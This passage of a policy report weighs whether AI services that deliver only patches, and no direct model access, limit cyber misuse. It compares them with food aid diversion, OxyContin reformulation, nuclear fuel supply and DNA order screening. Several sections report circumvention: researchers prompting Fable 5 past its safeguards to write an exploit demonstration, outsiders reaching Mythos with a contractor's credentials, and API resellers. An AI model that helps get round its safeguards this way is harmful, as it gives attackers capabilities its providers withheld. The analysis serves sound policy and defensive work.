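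These last comparisons are the most relevant to a result-only service, because the four who pasted in answers used the assistant much like one. They are also the study's weakest evidence, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The two who asked questions may have been more interested in learning. The main comparison is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, but it compares AI help with no AI help, not finished code with direct access.

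In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Sean Goedecke questions whether Shen and Tamkin's study proves that AI makes people slower and less capable, as some readers concluded. The study doesn't prove anything so general. Participants took the quiz straight after a short task, so it didn't measure what they would remember or be able to do months later. The assistant they used also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The narrower conclusion that people learn less about a task when they hand it to AI is much more plausible. Shen and Tamkin cite other research in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it.

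Result-only services have an advantage in preventing misuse because a user who has received only patches may have to learn to find flaws from scratch once the provider closes the account. Someone who had already learned would keep the skill.

The advantage is smaller if the result is dangerous in itself. An attacker can use a working exploit without understanding it, so learning little from it doesn't prevent misuse. The advantage is also smaller if the recipient is already an expert. A patch shows an experienced attacker a type of flaw to look for elsewhere, while a beginner might learn almost nothing from it.

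Honest users who want to learn lose out for the same reason that misusers do. If a junior programmer at the hospital receives finished patches for a year, she may become less able to write her own. She may also become less able to tell when a patch is wrong, since the AI group in the experiment did worst at finding errors. A service that relies on customers to review its patches could therefore gradually weaken their ability to review them.

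Explanations like those in Claude Security's findings would help her learn, and they would pose little risk to outsiders as long as they covered only the hospital's own code.

### Which results leak least

Results leak least when they concern one private system and its owner acts on them before anyone else sees them. The order in the table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no study has ranked these results directly.

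| Result, from least to most revealing | What a capable reader could recover |
|---|---|
| Patch for private software, installed before outsiders see it | Very little that works elsewhere, unless other software has the same flaw |
| Warning that a widely used program has a flaw | A reason to examine that program |
| Patch for a widely used program | The location of the flaw, which is useful until people install the patch |
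| Detailed finding about a widely used program | The location of the flaw and much of what an attacker needs to exploit it |
| Working exploit | A means of attacking any machine that still has the flaw |

A less revealing result may also be less useful. If Stenberg had received only a warning that curl had a flaw, his team would have had to search for it. For widely used software, the provider can send the full finding to the maintainers and leave the explanation out of the public release until most users have installed the patch. This will slow down some attackers, though others may still work out the flaw from the patch alone.

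The number of results matters as well as their content. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities if the user chooses the questions well. Even a service whose results each reveal very little therefore needs to limit how many each customer can request.

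## Resale, diversion and other sources of the same capability

Limiting how many results each customer can collect works only if customers keep the results for themselves and attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Restricted help can leak through diversion, as when a hospital employee sells a login. An attacker turned away by one provider can also download another developer's model, which is called substitution. A provider can reduce diversion by guarding its accounts, but it can do very little on its own about substitution, and stricter rules may increase it.

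### Food benefits sold for cash

Some of the best official figures on diversion come from food benefits. Selling SNAP benefits for cash is illegal, and American officials call it trafficking. Usually a shop rings up a false sale, gives the customer part of the sum in cash and collects the full amount from the government.

*The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, estimates that trafficking came to about $1.0 billion a year, or 1.6% of benefits, from 2015 to 2017. Under an older definition, which also counts shops that the government expelled for other reasons or later cleared, the figures are $1.3 billion and 2.0%. The 1.6% figure was still the latest official estimate in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025).

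Wilson worked out how many shops had bought benefits among those that investigators had visited undercover and those whose card records looked suspicious. These shops are more likely than others to be guilty, so Wilson gave extra weight to types of shop that investigators seldom look at, such as supermarkets, to make the sample more like the full set of shops that accept SNAP. This corrects only part of the bias. Undetected sales lower the estimate, but Wilson considers it more likely to be too high than too low. The study gives ranges in its main text, as GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended. Because the method starts from shops, it would miss a recipient who buys groceries for a neighbour in return for cash.

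Nationally, people sell about 1.6% of benefits for cash, but this trafficking is concentrated in small shops. Those shops take about 15% of benefits and account for 99% of trafficking under the newer definition, so their trafficking rate is more than 10%. An AI provider that sells through many partners could similarly have a low average diversion rate while one partner has a high one.

Officials also catch far less fraud than they estimate occurs. Route Fifty reports that states established fraud claims worth $68 million in fiscal 2023, or 0.06% of benefits, even though that total also covers people who lied about their eligibility. The years and categories differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, an AI provider that counted only the accounts it had closed for reselling would probably underestimate how much reselling occurs.

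### Whether thieves take more goods or more cash

Aid given as goods may be safer from theft than cash, which is easier to hide and spend, but people can still take some at each warehouse, lorry and village office along the way. *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution* (Olken, 2006) compared the amount of subsidised rice that Indonesian officials recorded as distributed with the amount households said they had received. At least 18% of the rice appeared to have gone missing.

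Cash programmes also lose money to diversion. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied a public works programme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where officials had been claiming wages that never reached workers. Biometric payment cards, introduced in random order across areas, cut these losses by about 41%. The programme paid wages in money both before and after the change, so the improvement came entirely from how it delivered them.

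Neither study directly compares theft of goods with theft of cash, and together they don't show that either form of aid is generally safer. Like the Indonesian voucher experiment, they suggest that how aid is delivered matters at least as much as its form.

### Access to Mythos through a contractor

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken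 from Mercor, an AI training company.

The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. As far as anyone knows, the harm was small, but only because of how the group chose to use the model. They had its general capability, and the access restriction could no longer prevent them from attempting an attack.

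David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from how easily the forum members got in.

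If the contractor could only have submitted its own code and received patches, the stolen credentials would have been worth much less. The forum members might have read reports on the contractor's software, which could be serious for the contractor, but they couldn't have asked Mythos to attack anyone else's.

Other people buy access. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to attackers pairing hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other programs send requests to a model. A reseller obtains an account and passes strangers' requests through it, so the provider sees one busy customer instead of many unknown ones.

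The hacking software itself is another example of diversion. Its developers made it for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, but criminals used it to attack other people's systems.

### Why a patch is harder to resell than a login

A login to a general AI system is worth roughly as much to a stranger as to the person selling it. Someone who stole a patch for a hospital's own code would struggle to sell it, because it is worth almost nothing to an attacker and the hospital, which values it highly, already has it.

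A login can also be used repeatedly. If an account allows 1,000 requests a month and its holder needs only 300, the holder can sell the other 700 each month without giving anything up. By contrast, a family that sells its food benefits has less money for food, which discourages some sales. A patch can also be shared without losing anything, but extra copies are no more useful to outsiders than the first.

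Because the provider can close an account, a careful buyer will pay less for a login. But a buyer who needs only one exploit may get it before the provider notices. The provider cannot recall a patch, though in the hospital's case it would seldom have reason to.

The difference shrinks when the result concerns software that many people use. A detailed report of an unpatched flaw in a popular program could attract many buyers, because each could use it against different victims. Such a report may be worth more than the login used to produce it.

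A dishonest customer could also sell access to the service, rather than results it already has, by submitting a stranger's code as its own and sending back the findings. This is another reason to enforce the ownership rule. If a provider doesn't check who owns the code, customers can rent out their access as they could a login, though only for this narrow service.

### What happened when OxyContin became harder to misuse

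Even a service that never leaks the underlying capability will prevent little misuse if people can easily get what they want elsewhere. OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, is a grim example. In August 2010 its maker replaced the pill with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed got the same drug, but people who had been snorting or injecting it lost the form they wanted. The new pill separated proper use from misuse about as well as any result-only service could.

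*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the pill was reformulated in 2010. The new pill reduced misuse as intended, most of all in the states where misuse had been most common, but heroin deaths also rose most in those states. The paper attributes up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the reformulation.

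*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) finds that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Total deaths from the two kinds of drug did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

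Neither study is a randomised trial, and heroin might have spread faster in some of these places anyway. But the trend changed suddenly in 2010, and two different comparisons agree, so a large effect is hard to dismiss.

Suppose a share *s* of the people who run into a restriction switch to a substitute, and each of them then does *r* times as much harm as before. The restriction removes a share 1 − *sr* of the harm these people would have done. If half of them switch and the substitute is twice as harmful, the restriction removes none of the harm. If 80% switch to a substitute that is half as harmful, it still removes 60%.

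Attackers probably differ from opioid users in both respects. Dependence gave many OxyContin users a physical reason to switch. A curious amateur may give up when a provider closes the account, though a professional criminal is more likely to look for a substitute. Heroin was also more dangerous than the pill it replaced, while an attacker who leaves a leading model usually has to accept a weaker one. But if the weaker model runs on the attacker's own machines, no provider is watching for suspicious requests, so *r* could be higher than the difference in skill suggests.

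### How far open-weight models trail

For most attackers, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, which anybody can download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cybersecurity skill. The research organisation Epoch AI, which published that finding in October, puts the average gap in general ability since January at only four months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that UK government testers found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

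The gap between open and closed models also depends on which open model an attacker picks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These figures are test scores, but an attacker cares whether a particular job succeeds. Software that gives a weaker model tools and divides up its work can make up some of the difference. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) describes a company in Prague that used a much smaller and cheaper model, with more sophisticated software around it, to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. The practical gap can also be larger than the gap in scores. In the Windows test by Xiao and colleagues, an attacker with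 the next-best model would have got no full exploits.

Because downloadable models lag by about half a year, withholding a model can delay misuse but can't prevent it permanently. If a provider designs a result-only service around a skill that is dangerous this year, anyone may be able to download a model with that skill by next summer.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why such gaps close. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of skill that needs less computing power each year. Toner says that something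 that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

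Sytsma (2026) models this economically in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Each group compares what a capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more groups want the capability, which widens the gap between the number that want it and the number the authorities are willing to let have it. Enforcement has to cover that gap. The controls fail if the burden grows beyond what the authorities can sustain, which can happen without any change in the rules. Failure requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence some of them.

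Suppose a capability costs $64 million to acquire when it first appears, and the cost halves every six months. Suppose also that a control, such as an export rule, quadruples that cost at every date.

| Years since the capability appeared | Cost without the control | Groups willing to pay | Cost with the control | Groups willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 million | 2 | $256 million | 0 |
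| 1 | $16 million | 10 | $64 million | 2 |
| 2 | $4 million | 60 | $16 million | 10 |
| 3 | $1 million | 400 | $4 million | 60 |

The control delays everything by one year, because a fourfold increase in cost takes two six-month halvings to undo. Multiplying the cost by *k* adds a delay of log₂*k* halving periods, so making the capability 16 times as expensive would delay everything by only two years. The number of groups kept out grows from 2 at the start to 340 in year three, but the number that the authorities have to watch grows too.

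Sytsma recommends using the time before the models spread to protect the other things an attacker needs to cause harm, since these may stay scarce afterwards. In software security, one of these is an unpatched flaw. This strengthens the case for a result-only service, which can keep the model from attackers while using it to fix the flaws they would need. A provider that only refuses dangerous requests also delays attackers, but it doesn't fix those flaws.

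### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and critics replied that attackers already had substitutes. Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

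On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Fortune (2026), it feared that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter against the decision. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories believed the restriction would hurt defenders more than attackers. According to CyberScoop, they described models of this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and pointed out that the government had not restricted OpenAI's comparable Daybreak.

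Stamos gave a fuller account in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He said Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations, which other public models would do without being tricked. Amazon had not, he said, got Fable 5 to do what Mythos does best, which is to search an enormous program for hours and then write complete chains of exploits. He agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws.

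Anthropic's tests support him on the narrower point. The company reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Stamos reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research.

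The best argument for the government's position is that the particular flaws were signs of a wider weakness. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so someone who got past one safeguard might get past others and reach abilities that the substitutes lacked. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to such attempts. However, it had found no method that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour, and government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

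On this evidence, Stamos was right about what Amazon had demonstrated. Blocking it could prevent almost no misuse, because an attacker could get the same output from a model that the order didn't cover. His objection is much weaker as an argument about Mythos 5. By his own account, nothing else was quite as good, so withholding it could still prevent some misuse.

The restriction also gave honest users a reason to switch to other models. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who expected companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve now that they couldn't rely on American providers. When honest users switch, the provider can no longer monitor their accounts for misuse.

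The government cleared Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless requests. The two weeks produced a better safeguard but gave defenders no head start, because they had lost the models too.

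### Whether defenders use the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period after a dangerous capability first appears and before it becomes widely available. She supports modest efforts to lengthen it, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, as long as defenders use the time. In cybersecurity, for example, she suggests teaching the operators of essential services what to expect, building the best models into defensive software and planning how to recover from large attacks. She accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

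Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla found and patched 271 flaws in Firefox with the Mythos preview, at a time when only the approved companies were supposed to have the model. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers had by September been issuing patches at record rates for months, while attacks had not risen comparably. A successful delay would produce this pattern, but so would attackers being slow to adopt the tools.

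The autumn was less encouraging. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws that people began calling "Black October", and cites reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert takes that strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. The NCSC then reported that attacks were rising. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A longer delay would have helped those victims only if they had used it to make basic repairs they had already been putting off.

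The same finding limits the benefit anyone can claim from withholding the strongest models. If attackers succeed with cheap models and familiar weaknesses, they don't need Mythos. Restricting Mythos could still prevent attacks that depend on new and difficult flaws, but that benefit wouldn't show up in counts of ordinary break-ins.

A more direct test would start with the flaws that defenders fixed while a model was restricted. Once an open-weight model of similar ability appears, researchers could run it on the old versions of the software. Suppose it finds 100 of Mozilla's 271 flaws, and 95% of Firefox users had installed the fixes by the day of its release. Then the delay protected most users from flaws that attackers could now find with the open model. If the open model finds none of the flaws, the fixes may still prove useful later, but the delay hasn't yet mattered for those flaws.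 If it finds 100 and most users are still running the old version, the delay gave defenders time to fix the flaws but didn't protect most users.

Researchers could also compare break-ins at organisations that received early help with those at similar organisations that had to wait. The companies that got Mythos first were mostly large and well defended, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the benefit. A provider that can scan only a few hundred hospitals a month could choose the order by lottery, as Indonesia did when it introduced food vouchers. If the hospitals that were scanned early suffered fewer break-ins than the others after comparable open models appeared, that would be good evidence that the head start had protected them.

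## Evidence from nuclear fuel and made-to-order DNA

Two other industries sell a finished product and withhold the means of making it, partly to protect outsiders. Countries can buy fuel for nuclear reactors without learning to enrich uranium, and laboratories can order DNA without owning a machine that makes it. This concern for outsiders makes both cases more similar to AI services than food aid is.

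### Why reactor fuel is safer to share than enrichment

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Enrichment raises the share by removing other uranium atoms, and the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant would have to remove 825 of the other atoms to reach the 4% typical of reactor fuel, but only about 167 more to get close to the 90% typical of bombs. A country that can enrich its own reactor fuel is therefore much of the way to producing bomb material.

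Delivered fuel is far less versatile. Fuel enriched to 4% can't be the core of a bomb, and a buyer without an enrichment plant can't enrich it further. It would still save a buyer with a secret plant most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb. Reactors also turn some of their fuel into plutonium. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that even plutonium from the most common type of power reactor can be used in weapons. A country needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. A cautious supplier therefore withholds both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and takes back the used fuel.

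Governments have never agreed to make this a general rule. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the leading nuclear suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that didn't already have it. The proposal failed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the Obama administration tried instead to attach conditions to some of its agreements with individual countries.

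### Bushehr and the fuel bank

Russia completed a power reactor at Bushehr, in southern Iran, that a German company had begun in the 1970s. The reactor began supplying the grid in 2011. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and Iran returns it after use, once it has cooled enough to transport. If both sides comply, Iran gets electricity without needing an enrichment plant and doesn't keep the plutonium in the spent fuel.

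The agreement didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium elsewhere. From 2021 its plants enriched some uranium to 60%, far above anything Bushehr could use. In June 2025 Israel and the United States acted on what the Belfer Center (2025) calls long-standing threats to use force against the nuclear programme, bombing enrichment sites but not the Bushehr reactor. This is only weak evidence of how dangerous delivered fuel is, because bombing a working reactor could also have spread radioactive material.

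By the test from food aid, Russia's restriction did not bind, because Iran had its own source of the capability Russia was withholding. But the fuel deliveries did weaken Iran's claim that it needed to enrich uranium to run Bushehr. Offering fuel is a form of self-targeting, because a country that wants only electricity has less reason to refuse a reliable foreign supply, so a refusal attracts attention. This is particularly true for a small nuclear programme, where, as Miller points out, enrichment is hard to justify economically.

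Fuel supplies are not always reliable, however, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors gave about $150 million for it, including $50 million backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. A country that meets the IAEA's inspection requirements can buy from the reserve if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't find another seller. Buyers pay the market price, which lets the IAEA replace what it sells.

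The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Reactors typically replace about a third of their fuel every 12 to 18 months, so this could run a single reactor for at least three years. A country with ten such reactors would use it up in about four or five months. The country would also need someone to make the uranium into fuel rods. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries made rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules. A government that fears a political boycott might reasonably doubt that any of them would help.

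### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Political scientists disagree about how much nuclear help a supplier can safely give. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied "sensitive assistance", which he defines as weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He excludes reactors and fuel services. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1945 and 2000.

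Kroenig estimates that this help raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, making it about eight times as high. If a country's risk without help were 0.1% a year, the help would raise its chance of acquiring weapons within 20 years from about 2% to 15%. The estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about twice to 28 times the risk without help.

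Selection may explain some of the estimated increase, because countries that already wanted the bomb were more likely to look for this kind of help, and some suppliers gave it because they wanted the recipient to be better armed. When Kroenig looked only at countries that already had weapons programmes, the estimated increase fell to 338%. He also compared recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, and found an increase of more than 1,200%. Neither method can fully control for how much a government wanted the weapons.

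The result also depends on very few cases. Of the nine countries that acquired weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's finding remains statistically significant if any one of these three is removed, but not if any two are.

The histories of these countries make a causal effect easier to believe. In 1958 Israel had only a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, supplied a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel had assembled a weapon. Some recipients also went on to help other countries. The Soviet Union helped China, which helped Pakistan, which helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. A country that had received only reactor fuel would have had no enrichment technology to pass on.

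Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that the danger extends well beyond sensitive assistance. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he finds that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

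Some of Fuhrmann's examples involve reactors supplied for peaceful use. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, he describes how the United States, then Iran's ally, gave it a research reactor, fuel and shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. Between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in that reactor. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied.

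In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that had received help to build a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, though the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of his analysis. He suggests that countries may have given up weapons in return for civilian help, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. He also replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

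Miller objects to Fuhrmann's measure of civilian help because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller looked at the reactors themselves instead. After he allowed for wealth and industry, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, but the difference was not statistically significant.

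| Study | Kind of help | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, bomb material, enrichment or reprocessing plants | Acquiring weapons | About 8 times the risk |
| Kroenig | Help in building a reactor | Acquiring weapons | Lower risk, but not always statistically significant |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian agreements of many kinds | Starting a programme and acquiring weapons | Higher risk, especially under threat |
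| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | Starting a programme | 1.4 times the odds, not distinguishable from no effect |

Miller's finding is limited by how few countries start a weapons programme. His percentages imply about 15 starts between 1954 and 2000, only four of them in countries with a power reactor running or under construction, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. He also leaves out research reactors and training, so he and Fuhrmann could both be right about the different kinds of help they studied.

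Miller gives two reasons why power reactors might not spread weapons, even though they give a country useful skills. Reactors draw scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they make the country vulnerable to sanctions on its fuel. A government that wants a bomb may therefore prefer to work in secret without a power programme, as Israel did. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq's chances of getting a bomb depended on buying a foreign reactor. Iraq pursued uranium enrichment instead, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

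None of these studies isolates the effect of delivering fuel. Their evidence is strongest against sharing enrichment and reprocessing, the means of production, and Fuhrmann recommends that suppliers require customers to forgo both. Their findings differ much more on reactors and training. For AI, the riskier kinds of intermediate help may likewise be those that teach a general skill or leave the customer with equipment, even if each piece looks peaceful.

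### Why some countries won't depend on foreign fuel

Suppliers like exporting nuclear fuel because it makes buyers dependent on them, which is also why some buyers are reluctant to import it. In 1957, American officials expected their country's lead in peaceful nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, according to a government report quoted by Miller. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the recipient's nuclear sites, including those it had built without American help. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station, which American companies had built.

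Iran also has grievances about foreign fuel supply. In the 1970s the Shah's government invested in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but Iran never received enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. In 2007 Russia delayed the first fuel for Bushehr, blaming late payments, while Iranian officials suspected political pressure. A government could cite this history to hide an interest in weapons, but the history would also worry a government that wanted only electricity.

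Other countries have accepted the bargain. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, which it had little interest in. It now has four working power reactors. South Korea, which builds reactors for export, has long pressed the United States for permission to enrich uranium, and in November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to that.

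Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a country wants secure fuel, a future weapons option or both. South Korea is one of three case studies of potential proliferators, with Saudi Arabia and Turkey, in a report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Even countries with nuclear weapons dislike relying on a rival for fuel. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed temporary exemptions because American power companies still needed it.

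### How DNA companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies supply a more varied product than reactor fuel, which differs little from one load to the next. A customer sends a sequence, the written code for a piece of DNA, and the company makes the DNA and posts it. The customer never operates the machine but chooses exactly what it makes. One order may be harmless and the next may contain part of a dangerous pathogen, so the company has to examine each one. Shevlane uses this practice as an example in his case for structured access.

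Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order. The company also checks that the customer exists, works where they say they do and has a plausible reason for the request. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason for an order that would be alarming from a private address. The company can then ship the DNA, ask for more evidence or refuse.

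Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common screening protocol. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world market. Companies outside the consortium may screen less carefully, and a customer refused by one company can try another. Each company also normally sees only its own orders, so it may not know what a customer has bought elsewhere.

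Tests have exposed serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, in an exercise approved by the FBI, 36 of 38 companies had filled orders that should have aroused suspicion. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could escape screening software. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Screening therefore needs regular testing and updating, much like the safeguards on an AI model.

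### When the buyer owns the machine

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA. In this report's terms, it has moved from ordering results to direct access. Honest laboratories have good reasons to want one, because it saves waiting for deliveries and keeps confidential designs in-house. But the company that sold the machine may never see what the laboratory makes with it.

The manufacturer can keep some control by vetting buyers, building screening into the machine, requiring users to log in, and having the machine check each sequence with a server before starting. If the machine needs special cartridges or chemicals, the manufacturer can also stop supplying customers it no longer trusts. But a buyer may resell the machine, and an owner has far more opportunity to tamper with software in their own laboratory than with software at a synthesis company. Checking sequences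 with a server also sends out designs that some customers bought the machine to keep private.

### Screening rules in the United States and abroad

American policy has relied mainly on conditions attached to research money. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required federally funded organisations to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declare that they screen orders and customers. It applied similar conditions to benchtop DNA synthesis machines. The framework could not bind buyers spending their own money, so it put commercial pressure on companies to screen but did not legally require all of them to.

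In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make compliance verifiable. Officials missed the deadline and had not released a replacement by the end of the year. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan also called for enforceable screening and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the industry.

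The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Companies in any country can also adopt an international technical standard. Screening has moved from a voluntary promise towards a legal duty, but a company in a country without such a duty can still undercut careful competitors by skipping the checks.

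### What carries over to AI

Central supply gives the provider a chance to check what a customer is getting. A DNA company loses most of that chance when it sells a machine that makes DNA, and an AI developer loses it when it publishes a model's weights. But the DNA tests suggest that central supply achieves little if the provider checks carelessly or competitors don't check at all.

AI providers can also adopt the DNA industry's practice of checking both the order and the customer. A provider can ask for proof that the customer owns the code, but it has no equivalent of a database of dangerous organisms. A newly discovered software flaw won't appear on any list, so the provider has to judge the result as well as compare it with known dangers.

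The nuclear cases suggest that customers will resent the dependence too, and that an occasional interruption can lead honest ones to develop their own supply. A reserve could help. For AI services, that might be a second provider that agrees in advance to take over customers' scans if the first one stops.

The largest difference is that software needs no scarce material. Enrichment plants need uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and specialised equipment, which export controls can delay for years. Downloadable AI models, by contrast, trail the best closed ones by only months. Running one takes computing power, but people can rent that for ordinary purposes. The long delays that nuclear controls have sometimes achieved are therefore a poor guide to what withholding an AI model can achieve.

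A fuel supplier also keeps influence over its customer, because a reactor eventually needs more fuel. Russia can withhold Bushehr's next load if Iran breaks the agreement. An AI provider can refuse to scan a customer's code again, but the patches it has already supplied will keep working.

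## What honest users lose, and whether the limits are paternalistic

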